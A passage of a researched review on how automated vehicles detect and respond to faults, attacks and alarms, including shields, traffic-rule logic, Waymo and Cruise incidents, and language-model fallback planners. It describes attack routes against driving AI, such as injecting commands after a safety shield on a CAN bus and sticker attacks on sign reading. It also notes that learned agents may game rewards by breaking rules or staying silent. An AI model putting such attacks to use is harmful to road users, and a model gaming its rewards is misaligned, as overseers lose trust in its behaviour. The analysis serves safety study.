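*Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, a driving-simulator study, cites earlier evidence that drivers often overestimate what automated driving can do and are unaware of its vulnerability to attacks. Attention is also harder to maintain across many vehicles. In a USENIX abstract on drone swarms, Wasif and colleagues say that operators cannot effectively supervise more than a dozen drones.

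The RAIL preprint does not describe its human supervisor or measure how often that person missed a danger, so its low takeover rates under attack are hard to interpret alone. The lower attack success rates do suggest that the shields helped. The selector could learn from better evidence, such as collisions and the shortest time to collision after each response. RAIL already calculates the time to collision, but a lidar attack can falsify it, so the feedback would need an independent measurement.

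### The simulated attacker stops before the shield

The control attack changes the command after the driving policy has produced it but before it reaches the safety layer. The shield can therefore still correct it. If the policy and the shield both want to steer straight ahead, and the attacker adds an error η to the policy's command, the final command is

u = (1 − α)η

If the steering command is off by half the steering scale, or about 10 degrees, an α of 0.8 reduces the error to a tenth of the scale, or about 2 degrees. A shield that only adjusts the false command, without calculating its own, would remove less of the error.

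If the attacker adds the error after the shield, the full 10 degrees reaches the wheels regardless of α. RAIL may detect the path mismatch and steer the other way in the next step, but only if its own commands still reach the steering. Such an attack is realistic on an unauthenticated CAN bus, where an intruder could bypass the shield by sending false commands directly to the steering unit. The intruder could also compromise the computer that runs the shield or falsify the measurements it uses.

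*Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Shin, 2026) addresses a related problem, conflicting control inputs caused by failed components or attacks. Chen and Shin evaluated their system on more than 15,700 test cases and report a 98% success rate in stopping incorrect decisions that could lead to rear-end collisions. Any such check protects the car only from commands that pass through it, so its position between the computer and the wheels matters as much as its success rate. Adding RAIL's simulated error after the blending step would be a simple way to measure how much RAIL's protection depends on where the blending happens.

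## Traffic rules as inputs, and when a vehicle may break them

German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but allows exceptions, for example when something blocks the lane. If a van breaks down on a city street where a solid line separates its lane from oncoming traffic, a self-driving car that treats the rule as absolute will wait behind the van until someone tows it away. The same problem can arise after an alarm, if the only way to the shoulder is across a solid line. The car would then have to stop in the traffic lane, even where crossing the line would be safer. None of the response systems described so far takes traffic law as an input.

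### Turning a rule into a formula

Before software can check a traffic rule, engineers must translate it into statements that are either true or false at each moment, such as "the car is in its lane". Temporal logic combines these statements with operators for time: G means "always", F means "at some point", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The formula G(in_lane) requires the car to be in its lane at every moment, so a planned path breaks the rule if even one point on it lies outside the lane.

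This basic form, linear temporal logic (LTL), gives only a yes or no. Signal temporal logic (STL) also gives a margin, called robustness. For a speed limit of 50 km/h, the robustness is the smallest value of 50 − v along the path, where v is the speed. A car that drives at 44, 48 and then 53 km/h has margins of 6, 2 and −3, so its robustness is −3. A negative value means the car broke the rule, and its size shows by how much. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses STL because a yes or no cannot allow for reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the limit to avoid an obstacle.

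Engineers can write an exception into the formula itself. One of the German motorway rules that Huang and colleagues use forbids driving faster than a vehicle in a lane to the left, unless that vehicle is in congestion, slow-moving traffic or a queue. A similar rule for the van might be

G(in_lane ∨ lane_blocked)

where ∨ means "or". But this version would let the car cross into oncoming traffic. Requiring the other lane to be clear fixes that, though a queue at a red light might still count as a blocked lane. Each correction makes the formula longer and gives the sensors another condition to judge.

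### Ranking the rules

A rulebook keeps the formulas short and ranks them. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from a theoretical proposal by Censi and colleagues (2019) and defines a rulebook as a pair (Ψ, ⪯). Ψ is a set of rules, each of which assigns a path a number for how well it complies. The relation ⪯ ranks the rules, and several can share a rank. Under a strict ranking, software compares two paths on the highest-ranked rule first and uses lower rules only if the paths tie.

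Adding up weighted violations is simpler, but it can lead to a different choice. Suppose the van leaves just enough room to squeeze past within the lane. The higher rule requires 1 metre of clearance, and the lower rule requires the car to stay in its lane. In this invented example, a metre of missing clearance has a weight of 1 and a metre driven across the line has a weight of 0.1:

| Action | Missing clearance | Distance across the line | Weighted sum |
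|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0.5 m | 0 m | 0.5 |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 20 m | 2 |

The weighted sum selects squeezing past, while the strict ranking selects crossing the line because only that keeps the full clearance. The two would agree only if clearance had more than 40 times the weight of lane-keeping. If the car had to drive 60 metres across the line, the ratio would have to exceed 120, so no fixed ratio works for every obstacle.

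Strict ranking can also produce bad choices. The car would drive on the wrong side of the road for a kilometre to gain one centimetre of clearance, unless designers treat such small differences as ties.

Neither method gets the car past the van if the car can wait, because a stationary car hits nothing and stays in its lane, so it breaks neither rule. The rulebook would need a third rule, such as "make progress", ranked above "stay in the lane". But with that ranking, the car might also cross a solid line to overtake a slow cyclist, so the software has to recognise that the lane is blocked before it changes the ranking.

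### Learning to drive around an obstacle

Bogdoll and colleagues built 1,000 blocked-lane scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. Each has an 80-metre route with an object somewhere in the lane. The agent receives a 128-by-128-pixel overhead image that includes the road, the obstacle and the planned path. The rules are to avoid collisions, stay in the lane and stay on the road. Avoiding collisions has the highest priority, and the other two rules rank equally.

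At each step the agent receives the reward

r = r_finish + l·r_speed + c_col·r_collision + ρ·l·(c_lane·r_lane + r_road)

The finishing reward is 60 if the car reaches the end of the route in the correct lane and 10 if it reaches it in the wrong lane. The speed term is −1 when the car's speed is outside 10 to 50 km/h. Each rule term is −1 if the planned path breaks that rule and 0 otherwise. The distance covered in the last step is l. The coefficient ρ is normally 1 but drops to 0.1 when the car approaches an obstacle, which reduces the penalty for leaving the lane or the road to a tenth of its normal value.

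This is a weighted sum, so the collision rule outranks the others only if its scaling factor c_col is large enough. The paper does not give the values of c_col and c_lane. If both were 1, the penalty for driving 20 metres outside the lane near an obstacle would be 2 points, while the penalty for a collision lasting one step would be only 1. The agent might also lose its finishing reward after a collision, but safety would not be the top priority under the rulebook alone.

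With c_lane at 1, crossing the line would be worthwhile even without the discount. The agent would lose 20 points over the 20 metres instead of 2, but it could still earn 60 for finishing. The discount may therefore help mainly during training, by reducing the penalty for failed attempts.

The agent spent the first 3,000 training steps learning ordinary driving in a simple urban environment and then moved on to the blocked lanes. The researchers set the training length at 40,000 steps and used 800 of the scenarios. They tested DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings, and Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network without such a model.

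In the baselines, each agent controlled the car directly, choosing from three accelerations and three turning rates. Both baselines failed to master the scenarios, and adding the rulebook made no clear difference. The researchers then had DreamerV3 choose a path for a separate controller to follow. This version did much better, and adding the rulebook improved it further. The paper plots distance travelled and a finishing score between 0 and 1 over the course of training, but gives no table of success rates. Neither measure reached 100%, and in most failures the car returned to its lane too early.

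Bogdoll and colleagues simplified the path-choosing agent's task by fixing the target speed and duration of each path, so the agent chose only how far to move sideways. It learned when to swerve and when to return, but because it could not wait behind the obstacle, it never had to decide whether crossing was better than stopping. It also couldn't slow down to let an oncoming car pass, and the researchers mention no oncoming traffic in their description of the scenarios.

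The simulator also supplied the obstacle's exact position, which the software used to activate the rulebook. This is the most difficult input, and a real car would have to get it from its sensors. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) presents the method as a way to handle anomalies that a detector has already found.

### In the reward, as a limit or as text

Bogdoll and colleagues put the rules in the reward. Engineers can also use a rule as a hard limit that removes forbidden actions, or have a language model look up the relevant law while the car is driving. In the street with the van, the three approaches differ as follows:

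| Place of the rule | When the car crosses the line | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | When the expected gain exceeds the penalty | The trained agent can still break any rule |
| Hard limit | Only if engineers have written in the exception | A missing exception leaves the car stuck |
| Retrieved text | If the language model finds and applies the exception | The model can miss or misread it |

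A traffic rule included in the reward shapes training but doesn't restrict the trained agent, which may break the rule wherever it has learned that doing so brings more reward. Huang and colleagues limit this risk by using an ordinary motion planner to choose the path. The planner generates possible paths, checks that the car can follow them without a collision, and selects the one that scores best. The learned part is a critic, which estimates the future reward from each position on a path. Since the reward includes the robustness of the traffic rules, a low estimate is a sign that the car may break one.

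This lets the car look further ahead. The planner covers only 2 seconds, so it may be unable to prevent a violation 2.1 seconds away. For example, a car overtaking a long lorry may still be obeying the law when it becomes too late to return to the right lane before a no-overtaking sign. A car that must reach the shoulder before the shoulder ends faces a similar problem.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on 100 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways, adding a no-overtaking sign to each. With the critic, the rating of the left lane began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres for a planner without learning. At the starting speed of 15 m/s, the extra 20 metres give the car another 1.3 seconds. But the critic received the distance to signs up to 100 metres away, while the planner without learning could detect them only from 50 metres. Some of the improvement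 may therefore come from better information rather than learning.

The evidence for safer driving is also limited. The researchers mapped how the critic rates each position but did not count violations. For the safe-distance rule, the average reward fell from about 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there, possibly because of overfitting. They ranked the safe-distance rule above the no-overtaking rule and put the rule on passing slower traffic last, but they trained a separate critic for each rule and reported no test in which two rules conflicted. Anyone who combines the critics has to choose weights, which brings back the problem with weighted sums.

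A hard limit is easier to check. Huang and colleagues note that a planner can discard every path that exceeds the speed limit. As long as the formula and the measurements are correct, the car will not choose a forbidden path. But if a hard limit also forbids crossing solid lines, with no exceptions, it removes the path around the van and the path to the shoulder.

Looking up the law avoids having to translate every rule by hand. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Driving with Regulation*, built a Traffic Regulation Retrieval agent that works in several steps:

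1. A model that handles both images and text, GPT-4o, describes the scene from camera images and writes a search query.
2. The agent searches a collection of legal texts for relevant paragraphs, then picks the five most relevant sentences.
3. GPT-4o sorts the results into mandatory rules and safety guidelines.
4. It checks each possible action against both groups and explains its verdict. The system selects only actions that pass both checks.

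For tests in Boston, the collection included city regulations, Massachusetts traffic law, parts of the state driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten unwritten driving norms. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios as text and used real driving data and a vehicle on the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles. In one scenario, a car is about to turn left on red from a one-way street onto another one-way street. Without retrieval, the model judged the turn illegal, but with retrieval it found the state law that permits it. Retrieval also found the rule that a car may pass a stopped school bus on the other side of a divided road.

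The boundary between law and advice was less clear in another case. A car on the through road at a T-junction may have the right of way, but the manual recommends making sure that other drivers yield. After retrieving this advice, the system marked continuing at constant speed as both unsafe and non-compliant.

The design is of little use to a car with a fault because its only actions are turning, changing lanes and driving ahead at different speeds. It cannot choose to pull over or stop. If every action fails one of the checks, the system has nothing to select. Cai and colleagues use retrieval to reduce the risk that a language model invents or misapplies a rule, but the model still has to interpret what it retrieves. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025), a survey that covers this agent and similar systems, calls for more research on combining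 sensor data with language-based reasoning before such decisions can be reliable.

### Closed lanes and a ban from California's freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to correct how its cars weigh competing demands. The public records of these corrections show what can go wrong when a car ranks such demands on real roads. They are not evidence about reinforcement learning, because it is unclear from them whether engineers set the priorities or the software learned them in training.

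In late 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The company explained in a filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that the software sometimes determined that the car was impeding the bus and should move. The feature had existed for some time, but the problem appeared only after an August update changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. An unsuitable priority can therefore go unnoticed until another part of the system changes.

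Waymo's fix prioritized staying stopped over getting out of the way, but that may not have been enough. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into further school bus violations, most of which happened after Waymo reported the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

In a similar case on 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These causes need different remedies, because reordering the rules cannot help a car that doesn't recognise that a lane is closed. Waymo's update addressed both causes and made the cars slow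 down when they might be in a construction zone. It reached the whole driverless fleet by 29 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* attributes these dates to a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways, saying the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV noted that the new incidents came after corrective action for those in May. The ban will remain until Waymo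 shows that its corrections work.

Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in other states, and on 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* cites 4,488 vehicles and eleven closed-lane incidents since 1 October, including three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a remedy.

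### When an officer overrides the rules

The Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 were carrying out a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes how patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to create a gap in the traffic, for example so crews can remove debris. The posted speed limit no longer applies in practice, and drivers must infer a temporary one from how the police are driving. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), several officers had to block the robotaxi with their cars, and the Highway Patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

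The recall on directed traffic followed a collision on 8 May. According to AutoSpies, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

Temporal logic can express what was missing. A rule that requires the car to stop only while it can see the signal lapses as soon as something blocks the view. The obligation should last until the officer releases the car:

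G(signal_stop → (stopped U signal_go))

The arrow means "if, then". If the officer walks away without signalling again, the car could wait indefinitely and still fail to satisfy the formula, because the operator U requires the second signal to come eventually. Designers would have to add another way to end the wait, such as a call to remote assistance. Waymo completed its own update for these intersections on 6 November.

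### Who may authorise an exception

Designers can authorise exceptions in advance. Waymo's cars generally keep to the speed limit, but eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reports that a company spokesperson confirmed they may go a few miles per hour over it for safety in extraordinary circumstances. Engineers can review such an exception before the car drives and correct it across the fleet. However, "extraordinary circumstances" still needs a definition that software can check, and Waymo's freeway incidents in May and November show that even familiar situations are hard to handle correctly.

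Bogdoll and colleagues' agent worked out the manoeuvre through practice, but the researchers had decided beforehand that a blocked lane justified an exception, and the simulator identified each case. Its success therefore does not show that a learned policy could cope with cases that nobody has listed. If the agent also had to decide when an exception was justified, it could break any rule whenever the expected gain outweighed the penalty. Cai and colleagues reject that trade-off for mandatory rules. Their system can depart from a general rule only if a legal text contains the exception.

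A person can also decide at the time whether the car may break a rule. A police officer has the legal authority and can see the road, but the car has to recognise the officer and understand the signal. Hogan asks what should happen if someone who is not a police officer waves a robotaxi through a red light, or if a police diversion leads onto a freeway where the robotaxi isn't allowed. In California, the officer's instruction in the second case would now conflict with the DMV's ban. Remote assistance staff could resolve the conflict, and Waymo's June remedy made more use of them in construction zones. The car would still need a safe way to wait for their answer.

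For now, the safest arrangement is probably to let designers define the exceptions, have a person confirm unusual ones if there is time, and leave only the path and timing to a learned policy. The policy could still make a crossing clumsy or badly timed, but it could not add new reasons to cross. A separate check would still have to stop the vehicle from crossing in front of an oncoming car.

*New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that police can cite the company that owns a driverless vehicle for its traffic violations, under rules the California DMV approved on 28 April 2026. To contest a citation for crossing a solid line, the company would need a record of what blocked the lane and why the car did not wait.

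## Explanations as inputs to the choice of response

An explanation of a car's behaviour can help people examine a case afterwards, as with the record a company would need to contest a citation. It can also help a supervisor step in while the car is still moving. A third use is as input to the response policy, so that the policy has information about the component or cue that caused the alarm.

The evidence for these uses is uneven. The case for explanations after an accident relies largely on hypothetical examples. Researchers have tested live explanations on passengers, but they measured the passengers' trust and how safe they felt. Language models that reason about an anomaly and then select a response have run on drones and a boat.

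### Explanations for people

Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) propose a three-part framework in *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving*. A controller turns each situation the car senses into an action, a compliance component tests the controller against safety requirements, and an explanation component gives reasons for the controller's actions in words or images. In their hypothetical example, two cars crash while turning left at a junction without signals, and investigators would use the stored actions and explanations to work out which car made the mistake. The example doesn't test whether the explanations would be accurate, and neither car uses them to choose its next action.

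A live explanation has to help someone notice a mistake in time. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 mph and accelerated. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could prompt a passenger to press an emergency stop button. But the message repeats the false reading, so it helps only a passenger who knows that 85 is wrong. A response policy that received the message could not detect the error by comparing the car's acceleration with the stated limit, because the two are consistent.

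Timing also matters. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers had either 4 or 7 seconds to take over. With less time they reacted faster but took over less well. They also cite an on-road study in which explanations on the windscreen increased passengers' trust and sense of safety. Neither result shows that an explanation led to a better response to a fault or an attack.

### Dividing an alarm between two signals

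An explanation can direct a response only if it identifies a part of the system. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) does this by dividing a model's output among its inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a gain among players who earned it together.

Suppose a detector receives two signals. Signal A is the speed reported by one wheel, and signal B is a camera-based estimate of the car's speed. The detector's score, from 0 to 1, depends on which signals it receives:

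| Signals received | Anomaly score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. If it comes after B, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. A's contribution is the average, 0.55. The same calculation for B gives gains of 0.1 and 0.4, with an average of 0.25. The contributions add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both signals and the score with neither.

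For n signals, the contribution of signal i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of the other signals, |S| is the number of signals in the group, and v(S) is the score when the detector receives only that group. The factor in the first brackets weights each gain so that the sum is an average over all possible orders of the signals. With 20 signals there are more than a million groups, so practical versions usually estimate the result.

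Most detectors cannot run with a signal missing, so the software has to fill the gap with values from normal driving. The choice of values affects the result. For example, a wheel speed of 110 km/h would receive a large contribution if the values came from city streets, but it is unremarkable compared with motorway data.

### From the attribution to a response

In the example, A accounts for 69% of the rise in the score (0.55/0.8). A response policy could replace a signal with an estimate from other sensors whenever that signal accounts for more than half the rise, and slow the car down if no signal does. This would be more precise than restarting a control unit or stopping the car at every alarm. RAIL's log of its dominant warning sign could support a similar rule.

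The weak step is the move from "A raised the score" to "A is faulty". SHAP explains the detector's output, and several physical causes can produce the same output:

| Cause | Wheel speed (A) | Camera estimate (B) | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wheel sensor fails | False | Correct | Replace A |
| The wheel slips on ice | Correct | Correct | Keep both and slow down gently |
| An attacker holds B steady while the car brakes hard | Correct | False | Replace B |

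In all three cases, the wheel speed looks unusual, the camera estimate looks normal, and the two disagree. All three could therefore produce the scores in the example, and the policy would replace A each time. Replacing A would be a mistake on ice, and under attack it would also leave the car relying on the false signal. An attacker who can manipulate the detector's input can also manipulate the explanation.

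Rerunning the detector after the response may not reveal the mistake. If the policy removes A from the detector's input, the score falls to 0.2, the score for B alone, whatever the cause of the alarm. A system like REACT, which uses the end of the alarm as its measure of success, would record a success. Comparing both signals with those from the other three wheels would be more informative. If those wheels agree with A, the camera estimate is the more likely problem.

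The 69% is also not the probability that A is false. Call that probability a, and suppose leaving a false A in use does 1,000 units of harm while replacing a correct A does 200. The policy should then replace A if 1,000a > 200(1 − a), or when a is above about 17%. SHAP alone cannot supply a, but engineers could estimate it from past alarms by recording how often the signal with the largest contribution turned out to be the cause.

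Atakishiyev and colleagues cite driving research that used SHAP for anomaly detection, risk assessment, vehicle positioning and the time drivers need to take over. They say this work measures how much each input contributes to a prediction, but they report no measurement of whether these attributions improved a vehicle's response.

### What the driving experiments tested

Cui and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to follow another car, and used SHAP to measure how much each input influenced its actions. The agent received the distance to the car in front and two components of each car's velocity, and could slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. The distance and the two forward speeds had the most influence on all three actions. Atakishiyev and colleagues, who analyse the experiment in detail, conclude that designers could remove the other two velocity components, which are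 presumably the sideways ones.

Removing low-ranked inputs would be risky for a response policy. The experiment ranks inputs by their average influence, which can be low for an input that matters only in emergencies. If the sideways speed of the car in front contributed nothing in 99% of situations and 0.8 in the other 1%, when that car swerved, its average would be 0.008. Removing it would simplify normal driving but leave the agent without a cue for the swerve.

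In their own experiment, the researchers asked Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos, about the car's behaviour in six driving scenes lasting 4 to 12 seconds. It answered correctly for three real scenes with ordinary questions and failed on three simulated ones. In one simulated scene, the car was turning right, but when asked why it was turning left, the model said it was avoiding oncoming traffic. In another, the model described a red light where there was no traffic light. In the last, the car drove through a red light and the model said the light had turned green.

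Six scenes are too few to estimate an error rate, and because every failure involved simulated footage, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the footage from that of the questions. It does show a problem with explanations produced this way. Video-LLaVA received only the video and the question, so its answer is a plausible outside account of the scene, made without information about how the driving software reached its decision. The answer about the green light would not have led a response policy to brake.

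### A fast detector and a slow reasoner

Language models can also reason before the vehicle acts, so that the explanation becomes part of the decision. In the work on retrieved traffic rules, a model checked each action against legal texts. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, gave a model a description of an unusual scene and a short list of fallbacks. Their system, AESOP, works in four steps:

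1. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The software compares the embedding with those of earlier, normal scenes. If even the closest ones differ too much, it raises an alarm.
3. A larger language model reasons about the danger and decides whether to continue or to use one of the fallbacks, such as landing a drone in a field.
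4. While the model is reasoning, a motion planner keeps the vehicle on a path from which it can still reach every fallback on the list.

The fast steps take about 0.05 seconds on a computer designed for robots. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of normal scenes exceed it. At ten checks a second, that would be a false alarm every two seconds if the scenes were independent. Consecutive scenes are similar, so the false alarms would cluster, but the larger model would still have to dismiss many of them.

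AESOP's planner assumes that the language model needs at most K time steps to answer, so the plans for all the fallbacks must be identical for the first K steps and can differ only after that. This usually makes the vehicle slow down. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, AESOP always reached the fallback area that the language model chose. An earlier method that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and a planner that looked for a path only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

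The 100% measures whether the drone reached the chosen area, not whether the choice was right. Sinha and colleagues tested part of the choice separately, using written descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might encounter. The models had to decide whether to continue or fall back:

| Model, with written reasoning | Correct decisions | Dangerous anomalies that led to a fallback | Harmless anomalies that led to a fallback | Average delay | Distance at 110 km/h |
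|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 82% | 28% | 3.1 s | 95 m |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s | 577 m |

The last column is not from the paper. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 made the correct decision 79% of the time, so the reasoning helped. But the reasoning took long enough for a car at constant speed to pass a lay-by half a kilometre ahead. Newer models have replaced both of these and may have quite different delays.

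The drone simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, about half the average delay later measured for the faster model. AESOP's guarantee holds only if the answer arrives within the limit, and Sinha and colleagues leave open what the vehicle should do if it does not. They also call for more analysis of whether the selected fallbacks are correct.

Their tests in the CARLA driving simulator covered only detection. The best text-based detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on normal and on anomalous scenes) of 95%, but it received a perfect list of the objects in view. A detector that worked directly from images had a false alarm rate of 5%. This rose to 57% when its normal examples came only from routes without anomalies, because it treated unfamiliar roads as anomalies. A response policy based on the original rate would badly overestimate p, the probability that an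 alarm is genuine.

AESOP also depends on what the cameras can see. It could recognise a traffic light on the back of a lorry, but a false wheel-speed message would not appear in a description of the road. Engineers could add a SHAP attribution to the model's text input, though the model might then produce a convincing argument from a wrong attribution.

### Reasoning before the alarm

A vehicle can avoid most of the delay by doing the slow reasoning in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, FORTRESS. During normal operation, one model marks possible fallback places in the camera image, and another lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". For each danger, the software sets a threshold based on descriptions of known safe scenes. After an alarm, it only has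 to compare places along the route with these thresholds and plan a path around the dangerous ones. A walking robot using this method treated a ladder as safe but a person on a ladder as a hazard.

On a drone, marking the fallback places took 5.8 seconds and listing the dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, the danger check took 0.011 seconds and the planner 1.28 seconds. A car at 110 km/h would travel about 39 metres during the check and planning, but almost 180 metres while a model marked the fallback places, so some of those places might already be behind the car by the time the model finished.

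With the best embedding model, FORTRESS had a balanced accuracy of 90% on invented descriptions of driving scenes. It correctly classified 83% of the dangerous scenes and 98% of the safe ones. The best of three models that classified each scene as it arose had a balanced accuracy of 86%. GPT-4o identified every dangerous scene but also classified 77% of the safe ones as dangerous, so a car relying on it would have few places left to stop.

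The planning tests involved drones landing on roofs. Ganai and colleagues mention vacant road shoulders as a possible fallback for cars but did not test them. They leave moving targets, such as a gap in the next lane, to later work. If FORTRESS cannot find a safe path to one place, it tries another and can log the danger that ruled out the first. This explanation comes from the same calculation as the choice, so it is a more trustworthy record than Video-LLaVA's account of a video.

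*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to boats. A draft international code for autonomous ships would require a vessel to enter a predefined fallback state when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and to let a human override it at any time. In the paper's system, software draws several short, numbered paths over open water on the camera image. A model that handles images and text then picks one or keeps the boat where it is. An operator can take over immediately with a joystick. The model can react to things that ordinary collision avoidance does not interpret, such as a flag warning of divers below.

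The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes. It matched people's choices better than simple rules based on the boat's surroundings, such as keeping to starboard, and kept the boat farther from fires. Models that took under 10 seconds did almost as well at scene understanding as slower ones. The whole sequence also worked in a trial on the water. Ten seconds may be acceptable on a boat, since Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that operators of automated inland vessels may need more than 20 seconds to take over. But a car at 110 km/h covers about 300 metres in ten seconds, and stopping in its lane is far more dangerous than holding position in a harbour.

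### Good reasons and good choices

*Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025) also evaluates language models by how often their evasive manoeuvres match those of human drivers in risky situations. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, matched the drivers in about 94% of cases. The comparison does not show that the drivers' manoeuvres were the safest available.

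The models also had to justify their choices. Llama did not score highest on any of the three reported measures of how closely these justifications matched reference texts. Qwen2.5 32B scored highest on one of them, although it chose manoeuvres less accurately than Llama. A well-written explanation is therefore weak evidence, for a supervisor or a response policy, that the response is right.

Simulating the consequences of an action is a more direct check. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) describes a language model that analyses the vehicles around a car, rules out unsafe actions and selects one of the rest. In one example, the vehicle ahead brakes sharply and other vehicles block the lane to the left, so the model chooses to slow down. A simulator then tests the chosen action before the analysis enters the dataset. This can filter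 out choices that lead to a simulated collision, but a wrong explanation can still enter the dataset if the action it accompanies is correct.

### When people correct the detector

Explanations can also help people judge whether an alarm was genuine, and their judgements can improve the detector. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from such feedback. It monitors the processor load and memory use of seven online services behind an automated valet parking application. For each service, a reinforcement-learning agent selects one of seven detectors, but it does not select a response.

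The agent's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of anomalies detected, was 0.69. The best single detector, applied to every service, scored 0.11. The researchers did not report a comparison with a fairer baseline, which would assign each service its best detector and require only 49 measurements.

A real software update then changed the services' normal behaviour, and the score fell to 0.52. The system took about ten minutes to detect the change because three statistical tests had to agree. The agent then retrained with feedback, drawing 40% of its training examples from before the update to preserve its earlier skills. The score rose to 0.65 on the new data and remained at 0.69 on the old. A response policy connected to such a detector would also need a new estimate of p after each update, or it would continue to treat alarms as more reliable than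 they now were.

Weiß and colleagues simulated the operator's feedback with the true labels, so every correction in the test was right. Real operators will miss some alarms, and the system treats any alarm that nobody confirms as false. RAIL makes the opposite assumption when the supervisor does nothing, since its selector counts a response as successful unless the supervisor takes over.

This rule could teach the agent to ignore real problems. In training, a correct alarm earns 40 points and a false one loses 15. If operators confirm a share h of the genuine alarms and the rest count as false, a genuine alarm earns 40h − 15(1 − h) on average. This average is negative when h is below about 27%, so an overworked team could train the agent to prefer detectors that stay silent. Weiß and colleagues plan to repeat the work with real operators, which would let them measure h.

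## Robotaxis that responded wrongly: San Francisco and Wuhan

In October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco drove on with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. In December 2025, robotaxis in the same city blocked streets during a power cut while they waited for staff to answer their questions, and in March 2026 more than 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan. These incidents show how a vehicle's choice of response can fail on real roads. No published account establishes that any of these vehicles had learned its response, so the incidents are not evidence about reinforcement learning. They also don't show how often robotaxis fail. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a report by an insurers' research institute, which found that Waymo's cars had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025.

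### A collision classified as a side impact

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

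Cruise (2024) published an investigation that includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in these documents to reconstruct what happened. In the table, zero is the moment when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

| Time | What the software detected or inferred | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan could meet | Kept accelerating |
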